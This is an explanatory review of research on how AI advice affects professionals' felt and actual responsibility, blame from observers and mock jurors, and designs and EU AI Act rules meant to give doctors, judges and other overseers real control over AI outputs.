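For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who were training to be general practitioners. The video interviews took place between March and June 2026 and lasted 38 minutes on average. Fifteen of the trainees used AI daily or several times a week. They mostly used language models such as ChatGPT, for example to suggest diagnoses they hadn't considered.

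Eleven trainees said that responsibility stayed with the doctor and couldn't pass to the AI. They didn't accept "the LLM said so" as a justification for a decision. One said that responsibility would really be shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal responsibility for its product's answers.

Trainees also described relief, because an outside perspective could make a decision feel easier even though they remained just as responsible for it. Several thought this gap between felt and actual responsibility could be misleading. Seven said AI might lead doctors to leave decisions to it or, as one put it, to "feel less responsible as a doctor".

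This comes close to Cummings's moral buffer, but relief is not the same as feeling less responsible. One trainee asked AI for confirmation because, unlike in a hospital, there was no senior doctor to call. A doctor reassured by a senior colleague may still feel fully responsible for the patient, and AI may reassure doctors in the same way. The seven trainees were mostly voicing a concern about doctors in general, not saying that they themselves felt less responsible. That would be awkward to admit to a fellow doctor in an interview, so more trainees could have felt less responsible than said so.

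Doctors in other studies gave similar answers. Most of the cancer specialists in *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* thought that responsibility stayed with doctors and their teams, but there was concern that future doctors might feel less responsible. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors said they remained accountable even when they didn't fully control how a system worked. A doctor quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* signed the treatment orders but was unsure how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers.

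Doctors are more willing to share legal liability than moral responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the public mostly holds doctors responsible for such harm, whereas doctors more often name developers and institutions. Doctors have an interest in sharing liability, but they also know better than most patients how little say they had over the system.

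### Choice and felt responsibility in an experiment

No study described here measured how responsible professionals felt with and without AI advice. The closest experiment used members of the public. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the drone experiment in which 274 people chose how to respond to emergencies and an AI sometimes restricted their options. After ten flights, participants rated how responsible they felt for a crash.

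People who had only one action available felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it, so their ratings followed the two classic conditions for responsibility, causal contribution and knowledge. Converting the reported test statistics into effect sizes suggests that the number of available actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in ranked ratings of responsibility, 21% for causal contribution and 7% for knowledge. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions.

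The lower ratings seem reasonable, because people with a single option could do little except take it or refuse to act. The other groups' ratings are more troubling, because the researchers had designed the last flight so that every action led to a crash, to make sure that everyone experienced one. People with six options had no more power to prevent it than people with one, yet felt more responsible. If they were thinking of that flight when they gave their ratings, the appearance of choice was enough to make them feel responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented.

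Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". An employer could give professionals several useless options and leave them feeling guilty about the system's failures. The professionals would then act as a moral crumple zone without anyone else having to blame them.

Participants with one option also didn't hold the developer significantly more responsible than the other participants did, so they didn't simply shift the responsibility they no longer felt onto the developer.

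### How observers divide the blame

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, tested how outsiders judge a professional who works with AI. They gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35, none of them legal experts, a story about a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating facts. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the AI only organised documents, made a recommendation that a human reviewer could change, or did most of the analysis while the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

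| Average rating | AI organises documents | AI recommends | AI does most of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| Reviewer's ownership of the decision | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |

The differences are large, with the version of the story explaining 39% of the variation in the reviewer's responsibility and 72% of the variation in the AI's. In an exploratory statistical model, control and ownership (how far the decision seemed to reflect the reviewer's own judgement) together accounted for about 1.2 points of the 1.7-point fall in the reviewer's responsibility between the first version and the last.

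That model provides little evidence about psychology, as Liu and Li stress. Participants read stories that described how much the reviewer could do, then rated how much control the reviewer had, so they may simply have repeated what they had read. The AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene also changed together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. No real reviewers were questioned, so the ratings show how much control observers thought someone else had, not the reviewers' own sense of agency.

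The result counts against a simple version of the crumple zone, in which people blame the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had. Participants blamed the reviewer less when the reviewer could do less, but they had read a short, accurate description of the reviewer's role. Readers of one 1979 newspaper article about Three Mile Island had to reach the end to learn that the plant's design made it hard to control. Observers may judge limited control fairly when someone explains it to them, and otherwise assume that the person in charge could have prevented the accident.

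### Mock jurors and the doctor who disagrees

In most experiments on blame in medicine, participants imagine deciding a lawsuit. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The experiments focus on the breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done.

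*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, either following or going against the hospital AI's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. German doctors took part because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American juries consist of laypeople.

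| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among the German doctors, it made a clear difference to the rating only when the dose was unusual, and among the German public only when the dose was standard. No group rated a doctor who followed the AI as significantly less reasonable than one who gave the same dose against its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from following AI.

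The results are less encouraging for doctors who override AI. In another series of experiments, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality.

A later experiment suggests that blame also depends on whether professionals examine a case before seeing the AI's output. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after AI had flagged the scan as abnormal. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell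 to 53% when the radiologist had also looked at the scan before the warning. The mistake was the same in both versions, but the extra reading gave jurors evidence of independent effort.

Neither case is a clear moral crumple zone. The radiologist was free to act on the AI's warning and knew more because of it. By the two classic conditions, it is reasonable to blame them more for dismissing the warning.

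But jurors know that this warning was right, which the radiologist didn't know at the time. If only five of every 100 flagged scans show a bleed, for example, a radiologist must dismiss most warnings and may dismiss a correct one without being careless. Penn State notes that mock jurors in earlier research judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned the AI's error rates. A hospital that records every warning but not how often they are false could therefore expose its radiologists to unfair blame.

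Participants in these experiments read a short text about an invented case and gave their opinions. A real jury hears experts from both sides and discusses the case, and many lawsuits settle before they reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes a doctor look careless than of how often doctors will lose in court.

### Do people who feel less responsible act less responsibly?

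The moral buffer is dangerous only if it changes behaviour. For that to happen, people must feel less responsible when they have less control, and take less care when they feel less responsible.

The drone experiment supports the first step, at least for members of the public who had almost no choice. The laboratory tests of the responsibility quantification model, in which people felt less responsible when they contributed less, also support it. For professionals, the evidence is mainly the trainees' concern that it might happen.

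The second step has less support. In the drone experiment, the people who felt least responsible made the most accurate decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong option. This result shows only that a perfect system can make up for any loss of care. An imperfect system might have removed the right option instead, without giving them any reason to question the one that was left.

Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people flew a simulated aircraft with automated help. Those who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of omission and commission. Having to answer to someone can therefore make people more careful, but a person can expect to answer for a decision and still feel they had little say in it.

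*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the only experiment here that tested professionals' conduct. In it, 96 licensed doctors diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and then decided whether to change their answers. Three groups read different statements about how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers, and a control group read none. In the "dynamic" group, reminders about responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

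| Arrangement | Final diagnoses that were correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors they were fully responsible made no clear difference, perhaps because they already assumed it, as most of the German trainees did. Doctors who shared responsibility equally were less accurate than the control group, as the moral buffer would predict, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Their confidence was also significantly further from their accuracy than the control group's was.

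The doctors' ratings of their own contribution complicate this explanation. Doctors in both the equal and dynamic groups took less credit for the diagnoses and changed their answers more often after seeing the AI's, yet one group had the lowest accuracy and the other the highest. Taking less credit for a decision evidently doesn't always go with making a worse one. Credit isn't quite the same as responsibility, though, and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt.

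The dynamic group may also have done better simply because the reminders prompted them to look again. A message such as "please check this case" might have worked just as well without mentioning responsibility. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had only 24 doctors.

Fear of blame could also lead to worse decisions, even among professionals who feel fully responsible. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the brain-bleed experiment, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistake "will be used against you". A radiologist who doubts an AI warning might order another scan to be safe, causing the patient anxiety and discomfort. The experiment measured what jurors thought of the radiologist, so it doesn't show how often radiologists do this.

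## What gives professionals control that is real as well as felt?

A measure meant to give professionals more control has to make them feel more in control and also increase their influence or make their decisions more accurate. Many measures have only one of these two effects. Settings that don't change a system's recommendations may still make a recruiter feel in control. An AI that removes every wrong option makes decisions more accurate, but in the drone experiment it left people feeling less autonomous. Researchers have tested most measures for only one of the two effects, and some for neither.

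### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a person can prevent harm from an AI system only if they meet four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A loan officer who can overturn a refusal has it, but one who can only send objections to an inbox that nobody reads has a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option is still real, so a doctor who must write a long justification to change a dose has causal power, even if they rarely use it.

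Epistemic access means knowing enough to tell when and how to step in. A recruiter may have the authority to reinstate any applicant, but she can't know whom to reinstate if she never sees the applications the AI rejected.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. A radiologist at the end of a long night shift may know what to look for but be too tired to concentrate on the scans. A very dull job can also make it hard to concentrate.

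Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite the best candidates and check the system for unfairness. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it.

In this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for preventing the harm, and an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions.

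The conditions come from philosophical argument and earlier psychology, not from a comparison of workplaces. None of them is a feeling, so they help only with the second test, whether control is real. They are most useful for identifying what a professional's control lacks. For example, an override button does little for a doctor who has no time to read the file, because the doctor can change the decision (causal power) but doesn't know enough about the case to judge it (epistemic access).

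### Judging the case first

A hospital could hide the AI's recommendation until the doctor has entered a dose. The doctor reads the file, enters 40 mg, sees that the system recommends 30 mg and then makes a final choice. Sterz and colleagues explain that a figure people see at the start acts as an anchor, because they then notice the facts that fit it.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Their predictions were most accurate when they judged each case before seeing an algorithm's estimate. But when a person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, which happened in 36% of predictions, seeing the algorithm's estimate led the person to a worse final answer about a third of the time. Many of the analysts who had already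 taken a side also changed it when the agent disagreed.

Recording a judgement before seeing the advice gives the professional something to compare the advice with. It also gives the hospital the first estimate it needs to calculate the weight of advice and so find out how much the system changes doses. But doctors have to spend time making a full judgement in every case, including the many in which they agree with the system. The experiment didn't show whether judging first makes people feel more in control.

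### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen built a program that shows the algorithm's advice only when it predicts that the algorithm is likely to be more accurate than the person. They trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier study. The person first enters a prediction and can revise it if the program then shows the advice. Otherwise the first prediction stands.

They tested this with 1,096 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each judged 50 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each defendant would break the terms. The researchers compared each estimate with 100 if the defendant had broken the terms and 0 if not.

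| When participants saw the advice | Average error | How often they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44 points | – |
| Always, after their own prediction | 42 points | 31% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 42 points | 68% |
| When the program expected it to help | 38 points | 74% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate than they were | 35 points | 72% |

The last arrangement is impossible in practice because it requires knowing what each defendant went on to do, but it shows how much a perfect program could achieve.

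People were far more likely to accept advice when they saw it only some of the time, even when those cases were chosen at random. They may pay more attention to advice they see less often. But showing advice at random didn't make people more accurate than showing it every time, so the improvement in accuracy seems to depend on choosing the right cases.

The program also changed the mix of mistakes people made. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants would break the terms. By the reported error rates, people who always saw the advice would wrongly suspect about 27 of the other 70 and miss about 13 of the 30. With the program, they would wrongly suspect about 16 and miss about 15. A court that cares most about public safety might not consider this an improvement.

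This design passes the accuracy test, at least for online volunteers, but the program decides whether the advice counts in each case, which the professional could decide instead. Getting no advice could also mislead a judge, who may conclude that the system agrees, although the program was right only 74% of the time about whether advice would help. A button for requesting advice would restore some impact control but might bring back the problems of constant advice.

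### Several options in place of one recommendation

A system can also present two answers and leave the professional to decide between them. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) describes an experiment in which doctors and medical students diagnose ten written cases. For the first five, they see one recommended diagnosis with an explanation. For the last five, they see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. In one group, a single system presents both diagnoses. In the second group, two systems argue against each other.

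Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the experiment, so the benefit of this design is a hypothesis. The fixed order will also make the results harder to interpret, because participants will have had practice by the time they see two diagnoses.

The experiment measures both accuracy and felt agency, which few others do. After each set of five cases, participants answer 22 questions about whether the system steered them, whether the decisions were their own and how responsible they feel. In one, they rate the statement that they would have reached "essentially the same decisions" without the system, but this rating shows only how independent they feel.

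Sterz and colleagues describe a stricter design that researchers have tested. The system works out a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, the person must choose from the set. On certain tasks, decisions made this way were more accurate than when people could choose any answer. The improvement comes from reducing outcome control, so a doctor who correctly suspects a disease outside the set can't select it. Letting the doctor go outside the set would restore that control but might make decisions less accurate.

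### Prompts that force a pause

Cognitive forcing functions are features that slow people down so that they think before accepting advice. A hospital might hide a recommendation for 30 seconds, or make the doctor open the allergy record before signing. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of how generative AI affects people's skills and judgement, such features reduced overreliance on AI, but users liked them less.

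The dislike matters in practice. A doctor who signs 60 orders a day would spend half an hour waiting for recommendations, mostly in cases where the pause changed nothing, and might start clicking through the prompt without reading it. Limiting pauses to high-risk drugs would reduce the delay. A pause might also make professionals feel less in control because the software sets the pace, even though they rely more on their own judgement. Ratings of how much people like a design don't show whether this happens.

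Rewards for accuracy could have a similar benefit without slowing everyone down. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives more detail on the experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which AI advice was almost always wrong. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. Rewarding accuracy made everyone more careful, and people became more accurate and more willing to admit ignorance. But it did not weaken the AI's effect, and people with AI remained far less willing to admit ignorance than people without it.

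### Explanations, controls and questions

Employers often try to give people a sense of control by explaining how a system works. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to test whether an explanation is enough. Each participant would use one of five versions of a mock news website, then rate how much they felt they could influence it. One version would show only headlines, and another would first show a notice about how the site used their data. The other three would include the notice and also let participants refuse to share their data, set how much of the news the AI would choose, or do both. The paper came out before there were any results, so it doesn't show whether people need control as well as an explanation.

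Everyone would see the same 12 headlines, whatever they chose. This separates the effect of the process from the effect of the news. But the settings would then give people no real influence over the result, so the experiment could address only how much control they feel.

Showing people what such settings change is one way to let them check that their control is real. In a later study, *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 19 people a mock-up of a video feed. Sliders set how much each type of data counted, and a coloured icon on every video showed which type had influenced it most. Someone who turned up a slider should have seen more icons in that colour. Participants said these features helped them understand how their actions affected the feed, but this was an interview study about entertainment. A parole officer using similar settings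 might reduce the weight of old offences and see a score fall from 8 to 6. The officer could then tell that the setting worked, but scores from different officers would no longer be comparable.

A design can also improve the work while making people feel less in control. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, asked 12 people in Japan, mostly students and office workers, to answer formal emails in three ways. They wrote some replies without AI. For others, they wrote instructions and the AI drafted the reply. For the rest, the AI asked short multiple-choice questions about the incoming email, such as whether they would accept a committee role, and drafted a reply from their answers.

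With the questions, people worked faster, found the work less demanding and were more satisfied. Outside readers rated these replies higher than those written without AI. But people had a weaker sense of having written the reply themselves, and felt less in control of its content, than with either of the other methods.

People using the AI could still change the result by ignoring its questions, adding their own answers or editing the draft before sending it. But the AI selected which points needed a reply and suggested possible answers. People therefore contributed less, so their lower ratings may have been accurate. This may be a good trade-off for a routine email, but it would be a worse one for a doctor's diagnosis, where the AI might omit a crucial question.

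### How an assistant should handle judgement calls

Some questions, like those the analysts faced about the farm advisory service, have several defensible answers. A good assistant should point out the choice before it writes any code. It could tell the analyst that "productivity" may mean yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, and give the strongest reason for each before saying which it favours and why.

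Naming the choice keeps the analyst from missing it in the code. Listing the alternatives lets the analyst compare options instead of judging a single argument. Stating the assistant's preference warns the analyst that the order or wording of the options may favour one of them. But the preference can also anchor the analyst's judgement, so it should come last, or only when the analyst asks.

This proposal is untested. IT之家 reports that the researchers who ran the trial with analysts suggested two versions, in which the agent either makes the strongest case for both sides or asks for the user's view first, but the trial tested neither. The email study is a reason to make the request for the user's view open-ended, because a list of ready-made answers already limits what people consider.

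The assistant could also calculate the result under both options. If the choice changes the estimated gain from 2% to 7%, it deserves the analyst's attention and a sentence in the report to the board. If the estimate hardly changes, the analyst can choose quickly. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible estimates. An agent could easily produce them all, which would show the board how much the answer depends on judgement.

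An assistant that debated every small choice would be exhausting. *When AI performs, what remains?* warns that an assistant that always agrees may make people less willing to revise their beliefs, while one that constantly challenges them may lose their trust and drive them away. Reserving the full procedure for choices that could change the recommendation seems a sensible compromise.

### What employers can change

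Professionals can't use their authority unless they have time to review the AI's outputs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline grades or choose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Choosing the enjoyable ones might make reviewers happier without catching more errors, so an employer shouldn't judge a review process only by how satisfied the reviewers are.

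Targets matter too, because an employer who counts only finished cases rewards people for not checking the AI's work. In the data-science test described earlier, Ma and colleagues found that people who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

Professionals should also be able to override an output without having to justify it more than they would justify accepting it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because they can't think of a good enough explanation. But having to explain decisions can also make people more attentive, so dropping all justifications could make them careless. A hospital could instead ask doctors to explain a random sample of their decisions, whether or not they followed the AI. This would put the same burden on agreeing and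 disagreeing, but it is also untested.

A way to record context would help the branch managers who had no place to note that a bankruptcy followed a natural disaster. But their notes would give them control only if somebody with authority read them. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose several layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects one patient's report, a developer looks for patterns across many cases and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can demand changes. If the branch managers' notes reached the developers, the managers could influence how the system treats later applicants. Gaube and colleagues warn that without such a route, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

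Professionals can also have a say in whether and where their workplace uses AI outputs. For example, the Danish breast-screening department limited the AI to low-risk scans so that trainees could learn from the harder ones. This is impact control over a whole service, which an individual radiologist does not get from the right to override the AI. The studies described here did not measure whether having this say makes staff feel more in control or improves their decisions.

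Maintaining people's skills is another reason to limit AI use. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that after doctors began routinely using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI use caused it, these doctors kept their causal power but lost some epistemic access. Regular sessions without AI might prevent such a decline and would at least reveal it.

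### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must build suitable oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to put in place.

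The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article also requires the system to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much, especially when it gives recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

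These rules cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is weaker, because a loan officer can know about the bias and still have only two minutes to review each file. The designs that reduced overreliance in experiments changed what people did before accepting advice, as well as any awareness they had of their own bias.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so employers can't rely on the original date.

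Article 14 protects outcome control better than impact control. An employer could let a parole officer override a risk score, as the article requires, and still keep the score in the file and count the officer's overrides in an annual review.
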